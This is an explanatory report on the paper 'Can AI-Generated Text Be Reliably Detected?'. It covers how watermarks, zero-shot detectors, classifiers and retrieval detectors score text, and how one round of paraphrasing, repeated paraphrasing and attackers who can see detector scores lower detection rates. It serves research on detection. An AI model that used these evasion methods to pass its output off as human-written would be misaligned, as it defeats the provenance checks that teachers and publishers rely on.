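# Paraphrasing attacks in "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" (Sadasivan et al., 2023–2025)

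## How AI-text detectors worked in early 2023 and how they are scored

*Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* is a computer science paper by Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, Aounon Kumar, Sriram Balasubramanian, Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland. It is about how far AI-text detectors can be trusted when a writer is trying to evade them. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-written. In the main case, someone has one language model (the target model) write a text and a second (the paraphraser) reword it while keeping the meaning. The detector receives only the reworded version. Four versions of the paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv, dated 17 March 2023, 28 June 2023, 19 February 2024 and 17 January 2025. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025 under a longer title ending "Stress Testing AI Text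 Detectors Under Various Attacks".

When the first version of the paper appeared, ChatGPT had been public for under four months. Schools and publishers wanted a way to recognise its output, and researchers had proposed several. The methods relevant to the paper fall into four kinds. Rewording can weaken some more than others because they rely on different traces in the text.

Some of those traces come from how a language model generates text. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a probability of coming next, and a sampling program picks one.

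### Soft watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the model's owner adds to text as the model generates it. Sadasivan and colleagues tested the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), another Maryland group. Before the model picks each token, the program runs the preceding token through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a scrambled number. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green list", containing a set share γ of the tokens, and a "red list". The program then adds a bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, and the model picks as usual. The green list therefore changes with the preceding token.

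With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. This strongly favours green tokens when many words would fit equally well, but hardly matters when only one continuation makes sense. After "Barack", the model will still write "Obama", even if "Obama" is red. The watermark is called "soft" because it allows red tokens in such cases. A hard version, which bans them outright, would block "Obama" half the time if half the vocabulary were red.

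To check a text, a detector needs the hash function and the random number generator but not the language model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should land on green with a share of about γ, so the detector measures how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. A hypothetical text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 would have 50 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 100, then z = 50 / 6.1, or about 8.2, which is above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use in their main examples. At that threshold, about 3 in 100,000 human texts would in theory be falsely flagged. The same text would drop below 4 if its green count fell to 74. A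 shorter text of 50 tokens, also half green, would score only 4.1.

In the group's own tests, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and texts of about 200 tokens, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts. Most misses were texts with little freedom of wording, such as passages the model had memorised and copied almost verbatim. Repetition can cause the detector to flag human text as watermarked, because a writer who keeps using a phrase that happens to be green accumulates green tokens. Counting each repeated pair of tokens only once corrects for this.

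The watermark is detected as an excess of green tokens, and rewording reduces that excess in two ways. The paraphraser adds no bonus to green tokens, so a replacement token is green only by chance. The replacement also changes the green list for the next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that removing the hard version of the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more, and they already listed automated paraphrasing among the possible attacks.

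### Zero-shot detectors

Most text has no watermark. Zero-shot detectors don't need one, and they don't need training on labelled examples. They run the text through a language model and use the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. The simplest detectors compute the average log probability per token and flag the text if that average is above a threshold. The reasoning is that a model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, while people more often choose words to which it assigns low probability. Similar detectors use each token's rank among the model's candidates, or the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates.

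These thresholds are crude. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) tested one based on total probability. On text sampled from the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step, it was 83% to 85% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier based on word and word-pair frequencies reached 93% on such text from the largest GPT-2.

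Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed a finer test two months before the Maryland paper. They started from the idea that a model's own text sits near a local peak of the model's probability, so that almost any small change makes it less likely. A human text has no particular reason to sit on such a peak, and a small change may move its probability either way. DetectGPT puts this to work in a few steps:

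- It makes many slightly altered copies of the text, up to 100 in the main experiments. Each copy has about 15% of its words blanked out in two-word stretches, and a separate model, T5, fills the gaps.
- It computes the log probability of the original and of every copy under the model suspected of writing the text.
- It subtracts the copies' average from the original's value and divides the result by the standard deviation of the copies.
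- It flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

As an invented example, suppose two texts of equal length both have a log probability of −200. The copies of the first average −215 and those of the second average −202, with a standard deviation of 5 in each case, so DetectGPT gives the texts scores of 3 and 0.4. A simple probability threshold could not tell them apart, but DetectGPT would flag the first. On fake news articles from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT ranked a random machine-written text above a random human one 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the best earlier zero-shot method.

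That result depends on access to the model that generated the text. Mitchell and colleagues found that performance fell when a different model did the scoring, and ChatGPT did not give outsiders the probabilities they would need. Paraphrasing creates a similar mismatch because the paraphraser chooses the final wording, which is no longer at a peak in the target model's probability. Simple thresholds also do worse on text from newer models. On news texts from five models of the time, an average-probability threshold ranked texts correctly 83% of the time. *DetectZoo* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing detectors, reports between 30% and 58% for the same kind of threshold on news texts from six later models.

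### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from labelled human and AI texts to tell them apart. The standard examples in early 2023 were two that OpenAI had released in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues built them from two versions of RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text, with 125 million and 356 million parameters. They trained both to distinguish the output of the largest GPT-2 model from WebText, the collection of web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Accuracy was about 95% on texts of 510 tokens, half of them written by humans, and fell below 90% on texts shorter than roughly 70 English words.

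Such a network learns whatever separates the human and AI text in its training data, which may be a habit of one model, one topic or one way of sampling tokens. In OpenAI's own tests, a detector trained on one sampling method could fall to about 50% accuracy on another, no better than guessing. Mitchell and colleagues found the RoBERTa classifiers about as good as DetectGPT on English news, clearly worse on medical texts and useless on German. Classifiers still have this weakness. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports some that come close to the best benchmark scores but fail on new subjects and new models.

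In the model card for OpenAI's smaller detector, staff at Hugging Face, which hosts it, strongly advise against using it on suspected ChatGPT text to accuse students of misconduct. These two classifiers are easy to confuse with OpenAI's later web tool from 2023, which used a different model. OpenAI withdrew that tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### Retrieval-based detectors

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed checking a text against a database of a model's past outputs instead of looking for traces in the wording. The company that runs the model stores every output, and when someone submits a text for checking, the system finds the closest match. One form of the method turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the angle between the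 lists, so that an exact copy scores 1. Another, which worked better in their tests, uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula based on shared words. If the best score exceeds a threshold, the system reports that the company's model generated the text. The paper was published at about the same time as the first version of the Maryland paper, which does not consider this method.

A retrieval detector measures how closely a text matches a stored record of the model's output. A faithful paraphrase has to keep most of that similarity, and how human the text sounds makes no difference. However, the company must store everything its users generate, which Krishna and colleagues put at about 5 terabytes a month for ChatGPT, and even a yes-or-no answer to a query may reveal something about what other users wrote. The method also can't detect text from models that people run on their own computers,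 because there is no record to search. A larger database produces more chance matches with human texts, and very short texts match too many entries.

### Scoring a detector

All four kinds of detector produce a score, and a text counts as AI-written if its score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly flagged at that threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI texts but also raises the false positive rate, so a detection rate means little unless both are reported. A common method is to set the threshold so that it flags 1% of human texts, then report the share of AI texts it catches. This is the detection rate at 1% false positives, written as TPR@1%FPR in the Maryland paper.

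AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. The 95% and 81% above for DetectGPT and its rival are AUROCs.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no AI text at a strict threshold. Two invented detectors, each tested on 100 human texts and 100 AI texts, illustrate this. Detector A scores 90 of the human texts below every AI text and the other 10, perhaps stiff and formulaic ones, above every AI text. Its AUROC is 90% because each AI text outranks 90 of the 100 human texts. But to flag only one human text, the threshold must be above the other nine of those 10, and therefore above every AI text, so detector A catches none. Detector B scores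 80 of the AI texts above every human text and the other 20 no differently from human texts. Its AUROC is also 90% (80% plus half of 20%), but it catches about 80 of the 100 AI texts at a 1% false positive rate.

| Invented detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 90% | about 80% |

Real detectors show the same gap. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 89% on one task but caught under 20% of the AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. Krishna and colleagues tested DetectGPT on unparaphrased AI continuations of Wikipedia passages. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 70% of the continuations from GPT-2, 14% of those from the larger model OPT-13B and none of those from GPT-3.5. Even with a threshold loose enough to flag 20% of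 human texts, it caught only 26.5% of the GPT-3.5 texts, compared with the 20% that random flagging would have caught.

The stricter figure matters most where a flag leads to an accusation. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 900 are the students' own work. At 1% false positives, the detector flags 9 honest students. About one flag in ten is wrong if it catches 80 of the 100 AI essays, and nearly one in three if it catches only 20. Loosening the threshold to 10% false positives would catch more of the AI essays but flag 90 honest students. Feizi, who co-wrote the paper, says in the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* that such errors can do great damage and that the accused often cannot disprove them. Krishna and colleagues think even 1% is probably too high in practice.

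Many later evaluations emphasize the share of AI text caught at a low false-positive rate. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) uses this as its main measure, and the best zero-shot detectors now do far better on it than DetectGPT did on GPT-3.5. At 1% false positives, the newer detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91% and 94% of text that had not been paraphrased, though the text came from fairly small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Two trained classifiers in the same test caught less than 3%.

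The last measure, perplexity, is a rough proxy for text quality. It reflects how unpredictable a text is to a given language model, and equals e raised to the negative of the average log probability per token. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Sadasivan and colleagues treat lower values as better quality, although dull or repetitive text is predictable too. Low perplexity also means high average log probability under the same model, which is what the simple zero-shot thresholds flag. A paraphraser that makes a text less predictable to that model therefore helps it evade such a detector, but also worsens its quality by this measure.

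## March 2023: rewording a text once

The first version of *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* uses sets of sentences to explain why rewording should evade detection. Among all the sentences with roughly the same meaning as a given one, the target model is likely to produce only some, and a detector has to flag those. If that set is tiny compared with all the ways people could express the meaning, a random rewording will probably fall outside it and evade detection. If the two sets are similar in size, a rewording will often stay inside the model's set, but so will much of what people write, and the detector must flag many human texts to catch the AI ones.

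Suppose a meaning has 1,000 possible wordings. If the model uses 20 of them, a random rewording has a 2% chance of matching one of those. If it uses 800, the chance is 80%, but a person choosing freely among all 1,000 would also match one 80% of the time. A watermarked model is closer to the first case because its preference for green tokens narrows the range of wordings it is likely to use.

The argument assumes that the paraphraser picks at random from all the wordings. A real paraphraser is a language model whose output has its own patterns, which a detector may recognise. A detector also usually checks a whole passage, so rewording has to disturb enough of the traces across many sentences. Experiments are needed to measure how much paraphrasing weakens detection in practice.

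### The watermark test

The Maryland group tested the soft watermark on 100 news passages from XSum, a collection of BBC articles. The target model was OPT-1.3B, a Meta language model with 1.3 billion parameters. A smaller model, based on either PEGASUS or T5, then reworded the watermarked output once. PEGASUS was designed for summarising, and DetectGPT uses a T5 model to fill its gaps. The paper's first version lists two results for T5.

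| Text | Tokens per passage | Green tokens | Perplexity | Detector accuracy | z of the average passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked original | 190 | 58% | 6.7 | 97% | 10.6 |
| Reworded with PEGASUS | 168 | 44% | 10.2 | 80% | 5.7 |
| Reworded with T5, first result | 152 | 43% | 16.7 | 64% | 5.1 |
| Reworded with T5, second result | 149 | 41% | 18.7 | 57% | 4.5 |

The values in the last column were calculated for this report, not taken from the paper. They come from applying the z formula to the average passage and assuming γ = 0.25, the value that fits the z-scores listed for two other texts in the paper's first version.

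After rewording with T5, the average z-score is still above the usual threshold of 4, which helps explain why the detector caught many of the texts. Individual passages score well above or below that average. If their z-scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, about 57% would exceed 4 when the average is 4.5, and about 64% when it is 5.1. Both figures match the T5 results, though the real spread is unknown.

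The 57% "accuracy" here seems to be the share of watermarked passages that the detector flagged, so it doesn't mean the detector was close to guessing. At a threshold of 4, the detector should flag almost no human text, so it is still useful if it catches 57% of reworded passages. However, a text that it doesn't flag may still be AI-generated.

Rewording also left a good part of the watermark in place. A quarter of the tokens would be green by chance, and the originals were 33 percentage points above that. The texts reworded by PEGASUS were still 19 points above chance and those by T5 16 to 18, presumably because many pairs of neighbouring tokens survived. The T5 texts were also about a fifth shorter, which by itself lowers z. At the original length, z for the second T5 result would be about 5.1 instead of 4.5. T5 was more successful than PEGASUS, but it nearly tripled perplexity.

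### The test on text without a watermark

For the other detectors, the group used text from GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and reworded it sentence by sentence with the T5 paraphraser. In the paper's first version, which used 200 passages, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The fourth version has a larger run of the same test, with 1,000 AI passages and 1,000 human ones, each about 300 tokens long. It reports both AUROC and the detection rate at 1% false positives:

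| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Detection rate when the attacker sees scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 92.5% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.3% | 72.6% | 88.1% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| DetectGPT, best variant | 97.6% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Average log probability | 87.9% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
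| Token rank | 86.8% | 27.7% | 44.4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Logarithm of token rank | 93.0% | 23.0% | 18.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Entropy | 61.7% | 91.6% | 2.6% | 41.1% | 5.8% |

Several of these detectors were weak even on text that had not been paraphrased. A threshold on average log probability had an AUROC of 88% but caught only 11% of the AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. DetectGPT's best variant missed four in ten, though it was not at full strength because it used 10 altered copies of each text instead of up to 100. On XSum continuations from OPT-1.3B, no variant of DetectGPT caught more than 12.5% of the unaltered text. Paraphrasing lowered the log probability detector's rate from 11% to 0.3%, but a university that relied on such a detector would already have been missing most AI essays.

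The clearest case is Kafkai, a dataset of articles on subjects such as cybersecurity and marketing. RoBERTa-large, the strongest detector in the table above, caught 0.6% of its GPT-2 texts before the attack and none after it. The detector's AUROC fell from 86% to 63%, so rewording did make it less accurate, but its detection rate was already too close to zero to fall much.

RoBERTa-large did so well on the XSum passages partly because OpenAI had trained it to recognise GPT-2 text. On XSum text from OPT-1.3B, one rewording cut its detection rate from 95.6% to 47.9%. On GPT-2 text in the style of PubMedQA, a medical dataset, the rate fell from 90.2% to 60.6%. The smaller RoBERTa-base lost most of its detection rate even on the GPT-2 news passages. One rewording can therefore lower a trained classifier's detection rate by anything from a few percentage points to most of its original value, depending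 on the classifier and the text.

A detector that can't tell AI text from human text has an AUROC of about 50%. After rewording, the log-probability detector scored only 17%, which means it usually rated the reworded texts as less like AI text than the human texts. It treats predictable wording as a sign of AI, and the T5 paraphraser made the texts less predictable, raising their mean perplexity from 15.6 to 20.1 under a larger model, OPT-13B. Someone who knew that a text had gone through this paraphraser could in principle reverse the rule and do fairly well, but a detector has to work without knowing that.

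The entropy detector improved too, probably for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues' version treats high entropy as a sign of AI text, and awkward rewording would tend to raise entropy. The detector's AUROC also rose on the OPT-1.3B, medical and Kafkai texts. It was still not a good detector, since it caught only 2.6% of the original GPT-2 passages and 0.2% of the reworded Kafkai ones. But the improvement shows that rewording leaves its own traces, which a detector can pick up even if nobody designed it to.

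### When the attacker can see the detector's score

The last column of the table gives results for a stronger attacker, who can submit texts to the detector and read the scores. The group made ten rewordings of each passage and kept the one with the lowest score. Every zero-shot detector except entropy then caught none of these passages at a 1% false positive rate.

A single rewording by T5 escaped detection by RoBERTa-large 7.5% of the time. If each of ten attempts had an independent 7.5% chance, about 54% of passages would have at least one version that escaped, but only 21% did. Some passages evidently kept whatever the classifier responded to, however often T5 reworded them.

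This setting is realistic for a public website that shows a score to anyone who pastes in a text. It is less so for a detector that only a teacher or publisher can use. Mixing the two settings makes rewording look more powerful than it is for an attacker who gets no feedback, and the paper's own figures are easy to mix up in this way:

| RoBERTa-large on GPT-2 news text | Before | After one rewording | With access to scores |
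|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 200 passages | 100% | about 80% | 60% |
| Fourth version, 1,000 AI passages | 100% | 92.5% | 79.2% |

Both rows include a figure of about 80%, but for different attacks. In the larger run, an attacker needed access to the scores to match the effect of a single rewording in the first version. Sample size may partly explain this. With 200 passages, a 1% false positive rate depends on one or two human texts, so a single odd one can move the threshold a long way, while with 1,000 human passages it depends on about ten. The fourth version does not explain the change, but its figures are better to quote.

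In the fourth version's introduction, Sadasivan and colleagues still give a fall from 100% to 60% for RoBERTa-large "after paraphrasing", without mentioning score access. The 60% is the first version's result for the stronger attacker. In the fourth version, that result is 79.2%, and the result for plain rewording is 92.5%.

According to the same introduction, the AUROC of zero-shot detectors drops from 96.5% to 25.2%. The 96.5% is DetectGPT's starting value from the first version, but one rewording lowered DetectGPT's result only to 59.8%. The 25.2% appears to come from the setting where the attacker could see the detector's scores, although the text never identifies its source. The larger run supports this reading, since DetectGPT's variants scored between 52% and 59% after plain rewording and between 12% and 20% in that setting. Some simpler detectors did fall to around 25% after one rewording,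 but none of them started at 96.5%. Citing the introduction's two figures as the effect of rewording a text once would therefore overstate that effect.

### How newer detectors handle reworded text

Ordinary paraphrasers have much less effect on DetectGPT's successors. Fast-DetectGPT replaces DetectGPT's many altered copies of a text with a calculation that needs only one pass through a model. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that a T5 paraphraser lowered Fast-DetectGPT's score from 96.8 to 95.3 on news text from Llama-3-8B, and by 2.1 and 2.7 points on two other datasets. In the Maryland tests, paraphrasing lowered DetectGPT's AUROC by almost 40 points. The comparison is loose because the texts and target models differ, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

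Scores averaged over all thresholds can hide a loss where it matters, though. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on text that DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, had reworded once. AUROC *rose* for five of the nine, yet all nine caught fewer AI texts at 1% false positives:

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
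|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 85% | 94% | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 83% | 91% | 69% | 59% |
| Lastde | 84% | 81% | 41% | 18% |
| Average log probability | 75% | 69% | 21% | 6% |
| RADAR | 87% | 86% | 24% | 21% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 72% | 81% | 23% | 19% |

Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related language models, Lastde tracks how token probabilities change through a text, and RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphraser. Shill and Nandi found that rewording made the AI texts' scores more uniform, which explains how both results can hold. Texts that had looked human scored higher, which raised AUROC, while some that had looked most like AI text fell below the strict threshold. They conclude that the paraphraser leaves its own signature on the text. The entropy result from the Maryland tests suggests something similar.

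That signature can also lead detectors to flag honest writers' work as AI-generated. When Shill and Nandi changed the human texts in the same way as the AI texts, the significant gains in AUROC disappeared. One test used back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back. RADAR's AUROC rose from 92% to 96% when only the AI texts were back-translated, but fell to 55% when the human texts were too. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, RADAR flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts.

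Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. Perrone and Romano separated the two cases by having a language model reword both its own text and matching human text. At 1% false positives on untouched human writing, Fast-DetectGPT caught 78% of the reworded AI text and Binoculars 83%, about 10 to 13 percentage points less than before rewording. They also flagged 31% and 15% of the reworded human text. Those flags are false accusations if a teacher wants to know whether a machine wrote the essay, but if the teacher forbids any AI help, they are correct and the detectors missed most cases. The reworded AI text was also easier to detect than in the Maryland experiments, because the same model wrote and reworded it. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for paraphrased text, likewise treats rewording a person's work and rewording a model's work as separate problems.

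Changing the subject or the model that wrote the text can lower detection more than rewording the text once. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found that, without any paraphrasing, Binoculars caught 99.5% of AI-written academic abstracts but only 44.5% of the AI text in M4, a collection from many sources and models. For eight of the nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested, which model wrote the text mattered more than any attack. A single detection rate for "paraphrased text" is therefore of little use without the model and the kind of writing it was measured on.

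### Undoing the paraphrase

In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tried to undo the paraphrasing before running a detector. They trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on pairs of originals and paraphrases to reconstruct the original from the paraphrase. If a separate classifier labels a text as paraphrased, the model generates 100 possible originals. The system then picks the one whose style differs most from the submitted text and runs an ordinary detector on it.

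They report an average improvement of 22% in AUROC across seven detectors on Reddit comments, scientific abstracts and film reviews. This is a relative gain. Averaging the results in their table gives a rise from 70% to 82%, or about 12 percentage points. Binoculars went from 77% to 89% on Reddit, while OpenAI's old classifier got slightly worse on the abstracts. The method also helped when they trained it on abstracts and tested it on reviews, or the reverse, so it had learned something general about how paraphrasers work.

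Rivera Soto and colleagues measured the detectors only by AUROC, so it is unclear how much undoing paraphrases helps at a strict threshold. Shill and Nandi got the opposite result when they tried it. They connect this to their main finding, since removing a paraphraser's own signature would make text harder to detect if that signature had made it easy to rank as AI-written. The defence may then work only where rewording has hidden more signs of AI writing than it has added. Rivera Soto and colleagues also count paraphrased human text as human, so their task differs from one where a detector should flag any AI rewording.

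Paraphrasers built to evade detection lower detection rates much more than the general-purpose ones discussed above. Shill and Nandi cite Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), who trained such a paraphraser and reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate. Perrone and Romano cite Meng and colleagues (2025), whose paraphraser evaded commercial detectors already in use. In a 2025 follow-up, Sadasivan, Yize Cheng and others again found that paraphrasing could sharply reduce detection across many kinds of detector.

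## From June 2023: rewording a text repeatedly

The T5 paraphraser in the Maryland tests had 222 million parameters and reworded each sentence without seeing the rest of the passage. Within days of the paper's first version, Krishna and colleagues released DIPPER, a much stronger paraphraser that is about 50 times larger and rewrites whole paragraphs. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translations of the same passage are paraphrases of each other. DIPPER can also use the surrounding text, reorder content, and reword as heavily or lightly as the user chooses.

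One pass through DIPPER cut DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT-2 text from 70.3% to 4.6% at 1% false positives. The soft watermark's detection rate fell less. On text from OPT-13B, it went from 99.9% to 96.2% when DIPPER changed little, and to 52.8% when it changed a lot. Krishna and colleagues' own retrieval-based detector did best. With a database of 15 million stored outputs, it detected 97.3% of reworded book passages and 80.4% of reworded Wikipedia-style passages.

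A footnote in the DIPPER paper mentions that an attacker could also feed DIPPER's output back into it. The paper doesn't test this because of the expected "excessive semantic drift", a gradual loss of the original meaning. The Maryland group tested it in the second version of their paper, from June 2023, using DIPPER repeatedly against both the watermark and the retrieval-based detector.

### Why another round helps the attacker

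In recursive paraphrasing, the paraphraser rewords the AI text, then repeatedly rewords its own output. It receives the original prompt each time, which helps it stay on topic. The paper labels the results pp1 to pp5, for one to five rounds.

Each round of paraphrasing breaks up some of the pairs of neighbouring tokens that provide evidence of the soft watermark. Once a pair is broken up, it is green only by chance, even after later rounds. Suppose a passage starts with a z-score of 15, its length stays the same, and each round leaves 60% of the remaining pairs intact. Over five rounds, its z-score falls to 9.0, 5.4, 3.2, 1.9 and 1.2, dropping below the usual threshold of 4 in the third round.

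Real texts probably lose their watermark more slowly after the first round or two. Names, technical terms and set phrases are hard to reword, so the pairs that survive one round are more likely than average to survive the next.

A retrieval-based detector's accuracy should fall even more slowly. If every round kept the meaning perfectly, a detector that matched texts by meaning alone would always find the match. In practice, each round may drop a detail or make a claim vaguer, and these errors can build up because the next round works from the altered text. If a paraphrase evades a detector that compares meaning rather than shared words, that suggests the paraphrase has changed the meaning.

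Krishna and colleagues' results fit this. After one heavy rewording, their meaning-based detector, searching a database of 3,000 outputs, caught 78% to 88% of the texts in five of six tests. In the sixth, on GPT-3.5's continuations of Wikipedia passages, it caught only 49.5%. Those paraphrases were also the least similar to their originals. The same model measured similarity and matched texts for the detector, so some agreement is unsurprising, but the word-based detector also performed poorly on these texts.

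### The watermark after five rounds

In the paper's second version, the group tested 100 AI passages and 100 human ones. The watermark's detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 99% to 15% after five rounds of DIPPER. The third and fourth versions used 1,000 passages of each kind, about 300 tokens long, and *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* now reports a fall from 99.3% to 9.7%. The two results agree reasonably well, because a rate of 15% measured on 100 passages has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, even before counting the uncertainty in the threshold.

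Five rounds of rewording did not remove the watermark completely. The detector still flagged almost 10% of the AI passages, compared with the 1% or so it would flag if no watermark were left, which is its rate for human text. That is little help to a teacher or publisher, because the detector would still miss about nine in ten AI passages.

A single round had much less effect, and how much depended on the paraphraser. With OPT-13B as the target model, one round of DIPPER lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7%, while one round of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a general chat model from Meta prompted to paraphrase, lowered it to 54.6%. The group used DIPPER for most of the recursive tests because it improved more steadily over successive rounds. Two rounds brought the rate below 50% in every setting they tried.

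Krishna and colleagues had lowered the detection rate to 52.8% with one heavy rewording of text from the same model, although their passages came from Wikipedia prompts rather than news. The amount of rewording in each round therefore seems to matter as well as the number of rounds. Repeated rewording lowered detection much further, to under 20% after five rounds in the Maryland group's tests.

They also tested an attacker who can see the detector's scores. For each passage, this attacker keeps the lowest-scoring of the five versions, which may not be the last one. On text from OPT-1.3B, the detection rate fell from 99.8% to 4.0%. This figure, like those for RoBERTa-large with score access, is for a more powerful attacker than the 9.7% figure. Krishna and colleagues suggest that companies could make such attacks harder by limiting how often people can query a detector, or by giving access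 only to verified users such as teachers.

Shorter texts were easier to disguise. In the fourth version, the detector did about as well as random guessing on recursively paraphrased texts of 50 or 100 tokens, the length of a social media post or a short product review. Five rounds of paraphrasing took about 36 seconds for a 300-token passage, so an attacker could process many short texts with little delay.

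### The attack on retrieval

The results for the retrieval-based detector changed much more between versions. In the second version, its accuracy was 25% after five rounds of DIPPER on 100 passages. In the fourth, which used 1,000 passages from OPT-1.3B and 1,000 human ones, it was just under 60%. The detector caught almost all the AI passages after one round in that larger test, so the attack depended on repetition.

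If both figures measure the same thing, the attack was much weaker in the larger test. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the margin of error on the earlier 25% is only about 8 or 9 points. The fourth version's discussion of retrieval does not mention the earlier result or explain the difference.

The two results may differ partly because "accuracy" has two meanings. Krishna and colleagues use "detection accuracy" for the share of AI texts caught at a fixed false positive rate. On that reading, the detector went from catching a quarter of the reworded passages to catching more than half. Accuracy can also mean the share of all passages, human and AI, that a detector labels correctly. With equal numbers of each, a detector that labels 99% of the human passages correctly and catches 20% of the AI ones has an overall accuracy of 59.5%. If the fourth version uses accuracy in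 this sense, the two results are nearly the same. The paper's description of the test fits the first meaning better, but the 60% figure is still ambiguous.

An attacker with access to the detector's scores brought its accuracy close to 50%. Depending on the definition of accuracy, this means the detector caught either about half of the AI passages or almost none of them.

The test also leaves out some defences that a company could use. Krishna and colleagues suggest, for example, that a teacher could limit the search to outputs from the weeks when students were working on an assignment. A smaller search would produce fewer chance matches, so the detector could accept weaker matches without flagging more honest students. That might let it catch some of the passages it missed after repeated rewording, but this would need testing.

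### The reply from the watermark's designers

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, who designed the soft watermark, studied paraphrasing in a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024). They had people and language models rewrite watermarked text, then measured how much of the rewritten text a detector needed to find the watermark. They argue that paraphrases tend to keep short sequences of the original tokens, and sometimes longer fragments, each of which contributes a little evidence that adds up over enough text. When people paraphrased the text heavily, the detector needed 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

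That is about 600 English words, and a false positive rate 1,000 times lower than the one in the Maryland tests. At first sight it is hard to square with a detector that misses 90% of passages. The z formula shows how both can be true. If g is the share of green tokens in a text, the formula becomes:

z = (g − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ))

For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length, so four times as much text doubles z. A small excess of green tokens can therefore be indistinguishable from chance in 300 tokens but clear evidence of a watermark in several thousand.

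The table applies this to both results. The green shares are rough estimates, calculated from the published figures assuming that γ = 0.25 and that every passage in a test keeps the same share of its watermark. A threshold of about 4.3 gives a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Text | Estimated green share | z at 300 tokens | z at 800 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
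| Strong human paraphrase | 31.5% | 2.6 | 4.2 | about 800 |
| Five rounds of DIPPER | 27.6% | 1.0 | 1.7 | about 5,000 |

The Maryland passages were shorter than the other paper's, and on these estimates five rounds of DIPPER also removed more of the watermark than human rewriting did. The 800-token result therefore doesn't show that 800 tokens would be enough to detect a text after recursive paraphrasing. By the same calculation, detecting half of such texts at a 1% false positive rate would take around 1,500 tokens per text. University essays are often that long, so the watermark could still be of some use there, but it would be almost useless for posts, reviews or short news items.

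More text makes detection easier only if that text carries the watermark. If a student adds two AI-written paragraphs to a long essay of their own, the student's writing dilutes the green tokens. To deal with such mixed texts, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues also tested detection methods that look for short watermarked stretches within a larger document.

If a watermark has disappeared entirely, so that the share of green tokens is exactly what chance would produce, z stays around zero however long the text is. The disagreement is therefore about how much evidence a paraphraser leaves and how much text the detector gets. The Maryland figures show that five rounds of paraphrasing leave very little evidence at 300 tokens, but they don't establish that longer texts would be equally safe for the attacker.

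### A newer watermark and the other detectors

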